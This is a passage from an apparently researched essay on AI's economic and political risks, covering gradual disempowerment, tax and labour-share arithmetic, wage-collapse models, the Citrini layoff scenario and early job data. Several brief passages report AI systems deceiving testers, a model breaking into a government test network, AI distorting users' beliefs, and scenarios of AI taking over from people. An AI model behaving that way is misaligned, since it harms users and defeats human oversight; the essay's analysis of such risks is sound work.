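Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own offering at more than $1 trillion. Critics also say the companies want rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to end open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

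The advertising theory fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he cited this as proof that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and raised the possibility of a ban on improving its products, which was unlikely to raise the share price.

Hubinger took a different risk by saying publicly, under his own name and while still working there, that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. This contradicted the reassuring message that a company usually wants before a share sale. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. The risks he and Coxon took make it more likely that they meant what they wrote,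 but have no bearing on whether they were right, because people also give up money and careers for mistaken beliefs.

Money can also keep people quiet. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises his worry that the industry's leaders will be tempted to hide warning signs. In September he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Former employees may also have reasons to stay silent. In reply to a reader's question, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never said so publicly. He no longer owns any OpenAI shares.

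Palihapitiya's charge is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Anthropic's policy chief asked for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones, and for a ban on selling the best chips to China. Somebody who sincerely feared extinction would want these measures, and so would a market leader that wanted fewer competitors. Amodei could be both, so the proposals have to be judged by whether they would reduce the danger.

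The companies' actions are a better guide to their sincerity than their publications. Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety policy in February. OpenAI started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki called for restraint. The one step that Anthropic took alone on 12 September, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, makes problems harder to hide but does not slow its training. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some of their tests after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, since it gave up a planned release while competing with Anthropic for customers and investors.

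## The argument that an economy without human workers would leave people powerless

The September warnings were mostly about AI systems that break rules or deceive their testers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could also lose control to systems that largely do what their makers want. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their paper, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference, presents an argument rather than an experiment. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Employers pay people because they need their work, governments build schools partly because educated people produce more and pay more tax, and companies make what customers will buy. Votes and laws also protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues think this protection has worked partly because governments and companies needed people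 anyway. If AI could do everything more cheaply, that need would fade without any AI rebelling.

This prediction links the human and economic disasters more closely than any other, because the replacement of human work causes both. People would lose their jobs first and then their influence, unlike in the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Employment would collapse permanently, but GDP could rise the whole time.

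### How people could lose their influence

The economic part of the argument is that competition would push companies to replace people with AI. A company that does so can undercut one that doesn't, and a company that waits for a person to approve every decision will lose to one that lets AI decide. People would lose their wages, their ability to strike and much of their influence as customers. Companies could still sell to each other, to governments and to a few rich owners, although the Citrini scenario casts doubt on whether these sales would make up for the lost spending. O'Neill and colleagues add that developers in an economy devoted to growth would in effect train AI to pursue growth, regardless of the effect on people.

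A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less to lose by neglecting workers. Governments also need people to staff their offices and armies, and those people can refuse orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd stopped firing on protesters and joined them, and the tsar fell within days. A ruler with automated police would not face that danger. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft laws that few voters or politicians could understand.

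The argument also extends to culture. Beliefs that stop people from working or feeding themselves have usually spread poorly, because the groups that held them did badly. If AI did the work, such beliefs could spread without anyone going hungry at first. AI could also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want, including how much power they want to keep.

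Each of these changes could speed up the others. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that let AI run businesses without human approval, and those laws would make the companies richer. AI-made media could persuade voters that human oversight is old-fashioned, and a government that relied on taxes from the companies would have little reason to disagree.

But these influences could also work in people's favour. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote for higher taxes on AI, and the money would help them keep their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. He makes the same criticism of a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights slowly weaken society until it collapses. He argues that in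 both, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas people have usually fought over new technologies and changed how others used them.

### What a falling labour share does to tax revenue

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that workers earn. The rest, called profits here, goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. Suppose labour's share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent while output doubles, and the government taxes wages at 25 percent and profits at 12.5 percent. Before the fall, three quarters of the government's revenue comes from labour. The proportion is about the same for American federal taxes, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

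| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 15 | 5 |
| Tax on profits | 5 | 22.5 |
| Total tax revenue | 20 | 27.5 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 20% | 14% |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% |

Workers' take-home pay falls from 45 to 15 even though the country has become twice as rich. The government could replace all the lost pay by raising the tax on profits to about 29 percent, and the owners would still keep more than three times as much as before. So the country could easily afford to look after its workers. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that workers could still make the government do so once they supplied only 18 percent of its revenue.

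In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that as capital's share of output approaches 100 percent, the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes, because people without jobs would still buy things. Those taxes might later stop raising enough if AI systems ran companies and reinvested nearly everything in data centres and power plants, leaving people little income to spend. Governments would then have to tax the AI's capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate is about 4 percent, a common estimate of how much people prefer consumption now to consumption a year later.

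*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a similar model, in which AI agents draw resources away from both human consumption and useful investment. If this drain grows faster than productivity, people eventually become poorer while GDP soars because of the agents' trades with each other and automated lawsuits. If productivity grows fast enough, there is plenty for both agents and people. Both papers describe what could happen under their assumptions, but neither measures such a drain in the real economy.

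Labour's share may not fall much. Long (2026) argues this in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, and advises governments not to change their taxes on the assumption that it will. Even a falling share need not hurt workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, a technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages, because workers would receive a smaller share of a much larger output. In the example above, output would have to grow sixfold for a 10 percent share to be worth as much as the original 60 percent. The same paper warns that if workers own little capital, a falling share could destabilise democratic governments even while wages rise.

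### Korinek and Suh's scenario of falling wages and rapid growth

A sixfold rise in output might not keep wages from falling either, if machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this case. It divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computers improve, machines take over harder tasks. Because the tasks depend on each other, workers remain a bottleneck and can earn high wages as long as enough tasks still require people.

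In the baseline AGI scenario, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, and machines reach it after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything, because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine would bring in for the same work. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is slightly more than a third of the original wage. Meanwhile, output grows by 18 percent a year, so labour's share of output falls towards zero.

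The growth rate comes from a short formula:

Growth = (A − δ − ρ) / η = (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 18 percent

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year once it needs no workers, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on the assumption that machines produce half their value every year. If they produced 30 percent, growth would be 8 percent.

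In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages depend on which tasks machines can do and how quickly automation happens. If machines can do everything after five years, wages collapse in about three years. If some human tasks are always too hard for machines and automation is slow, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep rising. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks unautomated. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, because by then there is so much capital that workers are scarce again.

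Several changes to the model would help workers. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. AI that sped up invention would raise wages along with profits. But a shortage of land or minerals would eventually stop growth and leave wages low. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that if robots lag behind software, manual workers might temporarily benefit at the expense of office workers.

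In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so the model leaves out unequal ownership. When wages collapse, the household lives on its investments and becomes rich. In reality, most people own far too little to do that. The model therefore shows how wages could collapse during a boom, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to people who had nothing except their wages.

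### Whether losing wages would mean losing power

Governments of countries that live on oil or minerals come closest to not needing their people's work. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI companies on the amount of text their models handle, uses these countries as a warning that governments with such income lose their incentive to look after citizens. Resource-rich countries tend to do badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review of the research, links it to corruption, conflict and poor government, but also to a purely economic problem, in which a boom in one industry draws workers and investment away from the others.

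Oil-rich countries have fared very differently. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives Norway, a democracy that saves its oil profits in a national fund, as a counterexample. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from if they are already strong. Saudi Arabia's citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free health care, but they cannot vote out their king. Disempowerment could look similar, with a government keeping people comfortable without giving them any say. Venezuela has enormous oil reserves and still suffered an economic collapse that drove millions of people abroad.

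But all of these countries still need people. Norwegians work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Saudi Arabia depends on millions of foreign workers. So the comparison can't show how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

Pensioners earn no wages, but in rich democracies they have a great deal of influence because they vote and own property. Legal rights can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But workers have a reason to defend pensions because they expect to retire one day, and that support would weaken if hardly anyone worked.

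### Whether ownership, votes and AI advisers would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI on growth, accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies. AI advisers could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax more than half of any income that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. He expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. If researchers work out how to give AI the right aims, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

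In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another participant added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments could starve if he lost them. Kulveit also argued that money can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered those executions.

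Davidson's argument is convincing about people who own a lot, but it offers little to the majority who own almost nothing. For them, rule by a few owners could be as permanent as rule by AI. Korinek and Lockwood suggest giving everyone a share of AI companies, or having governments buy shares through public funds. Davidson proposes giving people money that they would be legally required to invest, so that they could spend only the returns. Such measures would be easiest to pass while governments and employers still need workers.

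*What is Work For?* (2026) examines why welfare payments have failed to stop workers who lose out to technology from turning to populist parties, and whether work also gives people status and purpose. This evidence supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry that payments can't replace everything people lose with their jobs, but it also shows that displaced workers keep enough political power to frighten governments.

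Jedlička thinks the fight could begin long before AI can do most work, because people react to what they expect. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity". The opposition to data centres in 2026 and the Senate proposal to ban superintelligence suggest he is right about resistance. But resistance might fail, because a government that feared falling behind a rival could override it.

People could also use AI to defend themselves. Davidson imagines everyone having a truthful AI that represents their political interests and warns them when they are losing control. They would have time to respond because the process would be gradual. Kulveit replied that a government's AI would be loyal to the institution, not to the people in it, and that those people may have less real control than their titles suggest. A co-author said that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich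 and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some early evidence about whether personal AI would tell people what they need to hear. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. However, users rated conversations with these signs more highly, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. The signs also became more common during 2025, especially after May, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

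Evidence about institutions is weaker. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models governments that lose the ability to manage without AI. It assumes that this ability shrinks by 8 percent a year, which by itself would halve it in about eight years. But this rate comes from research on outsourcing and on how people lose skills when they rely on AI, and nobody has measured it in a government. Halving would take 23 years at the model's lowest rate, 3 percent, and about four years at its highest, 15 percent.

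### From lost power to permanent disempowerment or extinction

People without power could still survive, because keeping them alive would be cheap. If output grew by 18 percent a year for 20 years, it would be 27 times its original size, and supporting everyone at today's standard of living would take less than 4 percent of it. Mass starvation would happen only if whoever controlled the economy refused to spend even that much, or wanted the land and energy people were using.

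Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even terrible governments have rarely killed a large fraction of their people, but that those governments needed their people. Davidson tried to construct a story in which everyone dies anyway, but found it hard to accept. It required many decades of competition, during which people came to believe that AI deserved to replace them or refused to believe that they were in danger. Neglect alone would also be unlikely to kill the isolated communities that RAND's researchers worried about. A village that feeds itself doesn't need wages or welfare, so somebody or something would have to take its land.

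Permanent disempowerment is easier to believe, but it would still have to meet Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that people cannot realistically regain control. As long as governments need human soldiers and power stations need human crews, those people can refuse to cooperate. Timothy B. Lee thinks machines will need decades to replace soldiers and crews, which would give people much longer to reverse a loss of influence than the collapse of office jobs would suggest. If Cotra is right, they may have less than ten years.

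## The Citrini scenario of mass layoffs and falling demand

In Korinek and Suh's model, output grows by 18 percent a year while wages collapse. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes an economy in which wages also collapse, but which then shrinks because people without wages stop buying things. The financial research firm published the essay on 22 February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah, who came up with the idea. They labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote it as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. By then US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026.

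Unemployment also reached 10 percent in October 2009, so these figures alone describe a severe recession. They would amount to an economic collapse only if no recovery followed. According to Citrini Research, a recovery might not follow because companies would keep replacing workers as long as AI kept improving.

### From software discounts to failing mortgages

The story starts in the software industry. By 2026 AI writes programs so well that companies threaten to build their own software instead of renting it, which forces suppliers to cut their prices. ServiceNow, a real company, charges for each person who uses its software, so it also loses sales whenever its customers lay people off. In the story it cuts 15 percent of its staff and spends the savings on AI. Other companies do the same. Each decision makes sense for the company that makes it, profits rise, and the stock market booms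 until October.

In the scenario, AI shopping agents start looking for the best price on everything in 2027. They take business from companies that profit from customers' habits or impatience, such as delivery apps, insurers and estate agents. Office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and so many others make similar moves that pay falls in those jobs too. Shops and restaurants suffer because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, according to Citrini Research. People who still have jobs save more in case they lose them. As sales fall, companies cut more staff and buy more AI.

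In the scenario, debt makes the downturn worse. Investment firms have bought software companies with borrowed money, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers turn out to have financed many such loans with ordinary people's savings, regulators tighten the rules, and shares crash in November. By mid-2028 home prices have fallen 11 percent in San Francisco, and people with excellent credit are struggling to pay mortgages that looked safe when they took them out. The government collects less tax because it mostly taxes wages, and politicians can't agree on what to do.

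Nobody dies in the Citrini scenario, and it doesn't require misalignment, because the AI does what its users ask. It does assume something close to AGI, since the best systems are smarter than almost all humans at almost everything.

### The market reaction

The post that launched the essay had 19 million views within a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, the Nasdaq 1.1 percent and the Dow Jones 1.7 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Shares in some of the companies named in the essay fell much further, with the investment firm KKR down 8.9 percent, American Express 7.2 percent and DoorDash 6.6 percent, the broadcaster KQ2 reported.

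Investors had other bad news that day. President Trump had just raised global tariffs to 15 percent. IBM fell 13 percent, more than any of those three, and *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) links the drop to an Anthropic announcement about its programming tool. Shares in asset managers such as KKR had started falling the week before, after news that their competitor Blue Owl was limiting withdrawals, according to *Stock Market Update*.

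In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the economy and the approach of war. The essay contained no new facts, so the falls in stock prices are better evidence of how nervous investors were than of how likely the scenario is.

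### The demand loop in numbers

Suppose an economy produces goods and services worth 100 a year. Workers earn 60 and spend 90 percent of it. Owners receive 40 in profits and spend 40 percent of it. AI then lets companies cut their wage bill by 10 without producing less, so 10 in income moves from workers to owners.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Profits | 40 | 50 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 45 |
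| Owners' spending | 16 | 20 |
| Total consumer spending | 70 | 65 |
| Other spending needed to sell all the output | 30 | 35 |

Each unit of income that moves lowers workers' spending by 0.9 and raises owners' spending by only 0.4, so demand falls by:

10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5

Companies can still sell everything if somebody else buys 5 more. They could invest 35 instead of 30, and the central bank could encourage this by cutting interest rates. The government could borrow about 5.6 and give it to workers, who would spend 90 percent of it. Companies could also pass on their savings as lower prices. If prices fell by 10 percent and profits stayed at 40, the same money would buy more, and consumers would buy about 2 less instead of 5 less.

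If nobody fills the gap, companies cut production, incomes fall, and people spend even less, but each round is smaller than the last. With income now split equally, people spend 65 percent of it on average, so if other spending stays at 30, output settles at 30 / (1 − 0.65), or about 86. That would be a severe recession, but output would fall further only if AI moved still more income from workers to owners. Another shift of the same size would lower output to 75. The essay's claim that the decline has "no natural brake" therefore depends on AI continuing to shift income, because the fall in demand from any single shift eventually levels off.

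An example in the essay shows how part of the gap could close. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Half of the $30 million it saves on wages goes to AI suppliers, who use some of it to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) estimates that AI investment was already about 2 percent of American GDP in early 2026. A sudden fall in that investment could also cause a recession, but it would result from disappointment with AI rather than too much automation.

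### What the critics replied

Citadel Securities argued that companies adopt a technology much more slowly than it improves. In early 2026, daily use of AI at work was fairly stable, and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also take far more computing power, which would push up its price. Companies would keep their workers wherever AI became more expensive than they were.

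That limit may be far off for some kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $168, probably much less than a team of skilled hackers would charge. But the price of one test is a poor guide to what computing would cost if every office wanted it at once.

Citadel Securities also objected to "ghost GDP", the essay's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Total output equals total spending by definition, so if output rises, consumers, companies, the government or foreigners must be buying more. This is a sound criticism of the phrase, but it doesn't refute the whole scenario, in which real GDP is falling by the spring of 2027, because output and spending can fall together. The essay is inconsistent on this point, since it also says that in 2028 "the output is still there".

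Citadel Securities thinks AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if five things happened together: adoption accelerated, AI replaced nearly all labour, computing power grew without limit, governments did nothing, and there was hardly anything to invest profits in. A recession would not require all five. In the example above, AI moved only a sixth of wages to owners and still left a gap of 5 percent of output. But a gap that lasted for many years would require most of these conditions.

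Krugman accepts that AI might wipe out whole industries quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops, but he can't think of a case in which this kind of disruption caused a general economic crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. He argues that if AI makes companies more productive, prices fall and people in other industries can afford to buy more. He sees one exception: the losers might owe so much money that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he found no evidence for this.

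The second half of the essay is mostly about that exception. Lower prices don't reduce what a borrower owes, and Citrini Research points to more than $2.5 trillion of private lending and $13 trillion of home loans. But these figures are totals of all such debt, and don't show how many borrowers would lose their incomes or how many of those would default.

Krugman's main argument depends on companies passing on their savings through lower prices. Genre and Parpais describe a spring 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years and moderately reduce employment, but not to lower their selling prices significantly. Competition could still force prices down. If it doesn't, more of the gain would go to owners, who spend less of it.

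The deepest disagreement is about new jobs. Citadel Securities notes that in 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early 21st century. He was right that productivity would soar, but people chose to buy more and better things instead of working much less, and making those things created jobs. Citrini Research accepts that past technologies created jobs. It gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. But it argues that AI is different because AI could also do the new jobs. If that's right, past technologies are a poor guide, but if people stay better than AI at enough tasks, laid-off workers will eventually find other work, though not necessarily at the same pay.

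### The best case for the scenario

Companies might be expected to stop laying people off once they saw that it was costing them customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why they might not, even if all of them could see the danger. In their model, a job costs w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Laid-off workers replace a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore costs the industry ℓ in sales:

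ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

If there are N equal companies, the one that automates the job loses only ℓ/N, and its competitors lose the rest. Let k measure how quickly further jobs become harder to automate. As long as some jobs remain, the fraction that companies automate is:

Each company acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k

All companies acting together: (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose a job pays 100, AI can do it for 30, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Automating the job saves 70 but reduces the industry's sales by 35. If the industry has ten companies, the one that automates bears only 3.5 of that loss. It gains 66.5 while the industry gains 35, so each company automates 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for all ten. Their profits end up lower than if they had all automated less, and workers lose too. A company with no competitors would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate too much.

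An agreement to hold back would fail because each company could gain by breaking it. A universal basic income would raise living standards but leave the incentive to automate unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation removes the excess automation. In this example, the tax would be 31.5 for each automated job, equal to the loss that automating the job imposes on the company's nine competitors.

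The model is a good argument against expecting self-interest to prevent the layoffs, but it is weaker evidence that demand in the whole economy would fall. In the basic version, wages are fixed, AI doesn't increase output, and owners buy none of the industry's products, though later versions relax these assumptions. The result also depends heavily on η. If laid-off workers could replace all of their income, η would be 1, ℓ would be zero, and companies would have no reason to regret automating. The essay's critics expect η to be high, but the model can't be used to check this because η is one of its inputs.

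Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports historical evidence that partly supports the scenario. In the late 18th and early 19th centuries, British output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Allen thinks that America and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. His examples make it more believable that workers could miss out on the gains from AI for decades. But British output kept growing throughout the first pause, so it isn't a precedent for a collapse of demand.

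### How speed and policy decide the outcome

Labour's share of American income fell from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, according to Citrini Research, and the economy recovered from every recession in that period. In the scenario, the share falls by another 10 percentage points in four years, about 16 times as fast. Companies would have less time to find new investments and workers less time to find new jobs, leaving the central bank and the government to make up for the lost demand.

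The layoffs would also have to happen very quickly. Citadel Securities put unemployment at about 4.3 percent in February 2026. If office workers hold half of all jobs, as the essay assumes, about one in eight of them would have to lose their jobs and not find other work before unemployment reached 10.2 percent. In an interview after the essay came out, Shah described a milder case in which companies cut 5 percent of white-collar workers (Bloomberg, *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI*, 2026). Even if none of them found other work, unemployment would stay below 7 percent.

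Axios doubted that Washington would respond as feebly as in the essay's scenario. In March 2020 Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief within weeks of the first Covid lockdowns, and household income rose that year even though unemployment briefly approached 15 percent. A shortage of demand is also one of the easier problems for a government to treat with money, because idle workers and unsold goods make extra spending less likely to cause inflation.

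Citrini Research replies that Covid relief was temporary, whereas people replaced by AI might need permanent support. High earners might also live on their savings for two or three quarters, hiding the problem until it was well advanced. These are good reasons to expect a slow or inadequate response. It is harder to believe that politicians would still be arguing after a year of rising unemployment in the middle of a presidential election. Shah himself wants governments to tax windfall gains from AI to cushion the job losses, so he evidently thinks policy could prevent the worst.

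*AI 2027* also describes AI taking office jobs on a huge scale in 2028, but in that scenario tax revenue rises as fast as output and the government pays displaced workers generously. In the Citrini scenario, federal revenue is 12 percent below official projections, and households get little help. The scenarios differ mainly in whether the money from automation reaches the people who lose their jobs.

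More capable AI would not necessarily make a shortage of demand worse. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, machines produce half their own value every year, so owners have a strong reason to spend their profits on more machines. That investment would replace workers' spending. A lasting shortage of demand is easier to imagine with AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because it would take away wages without making many new investments worthwhile. Such AI would be far less capable than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

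A slump might also delay more dangerous systems, by provoking public anger as well as by reducing investment. In the essay, protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Kraus thought this sort of anger might lead to controls on AI, although in the scenario the technology keeps improving anyway.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 percent, which is a little slower but far from the collapse of office work described in the essay.

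Young people have done worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. That puts the exposed group 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept up, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines occur mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

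Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and persists when they exclude technology companies. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in America and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

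France shows much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But departures have fallen as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a similar decline in Canada. Finding work also became harder for young Canadians in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause.

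None of this damage would start the Citrini loop, which depends on companies dismissing experienced, well-paid people who have mortgages and do much of the country's spending. A graduate who can't find a first job suffers a real loss, but never had a large salary to stop spending or a mortgage to default on. Lower hiring could lead to bigger problems later if companies found they could manage without replacing the people who retire.

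Some companies have already made cuts like those in the essay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that in February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The payroll data up to June show no wave of such layoffs.

### Amodei's forecast and the economists' letter

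In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) describes how his emphasis has changed since then in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he stressed that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people could expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

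Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a much calmer account in July. He said AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose work includes many tasks that customers use Claude to automate. He argued that AI's abilities are too uneven to replace whole jobs, since no occupation consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and people still need to direct Claude in complex work and catch its mistakes.

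Amodei could still be right despite McCrory's figures, because the five years in his prediction run until 2030. The figures also probably miss some of the effect on young people. Official statistics usually classify the unemployed by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted under any occupation. But if AI were already replacing office workers on the scale that Amodei and the essay describe, some of those job losses should be visible in the figures.

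The next year will be a better test. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. In the Citrini scenario, America is in recession by then, and new claims for unemployment benefit are about to reach their highest level since April 2020. The scenario also includes 1.7 unemployed people for every vacancy by the autumn of 2026. According to McCrory, there was roughly one in June 2026.

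Eleven days before Lichtenberg reported McCrory's views, hundreds of economists and AI researchers published a letter that sounds more alarming. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The four-sentence letter says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. It warns that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing both big gains in living standards and risks such as large-scale job losses (full text in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026)). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates and, as Fortune (2026) reports, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

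Two days later the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures, including those of Krugman and Tyler Cowen, another economist who had criticised the Citrini essay, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They had not changed their minds about the essay. The letter allows ten years, gives no probability and doesn't predict a fall in demand, so an economist can sign it and still think that a slump by 2028 makes no sense. It is good evidence that many leading economists now take a radical transformation seriously, but it doesn't support any particular account of what would follow, and Korinek described the profession's position as "driving in the fog".

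## Warnings that AI could set off a financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system and lends to governments in trouble, is more worried that AI will earn too little than that it will do people's jobs too well, as in the Citrini scenario. In November 2026 its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that a wobble could cause "financial stability troubles" (Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*). The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 despite a war in the Middle East and oil above $100 a barrel, because AI investment was offsetting the damage (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

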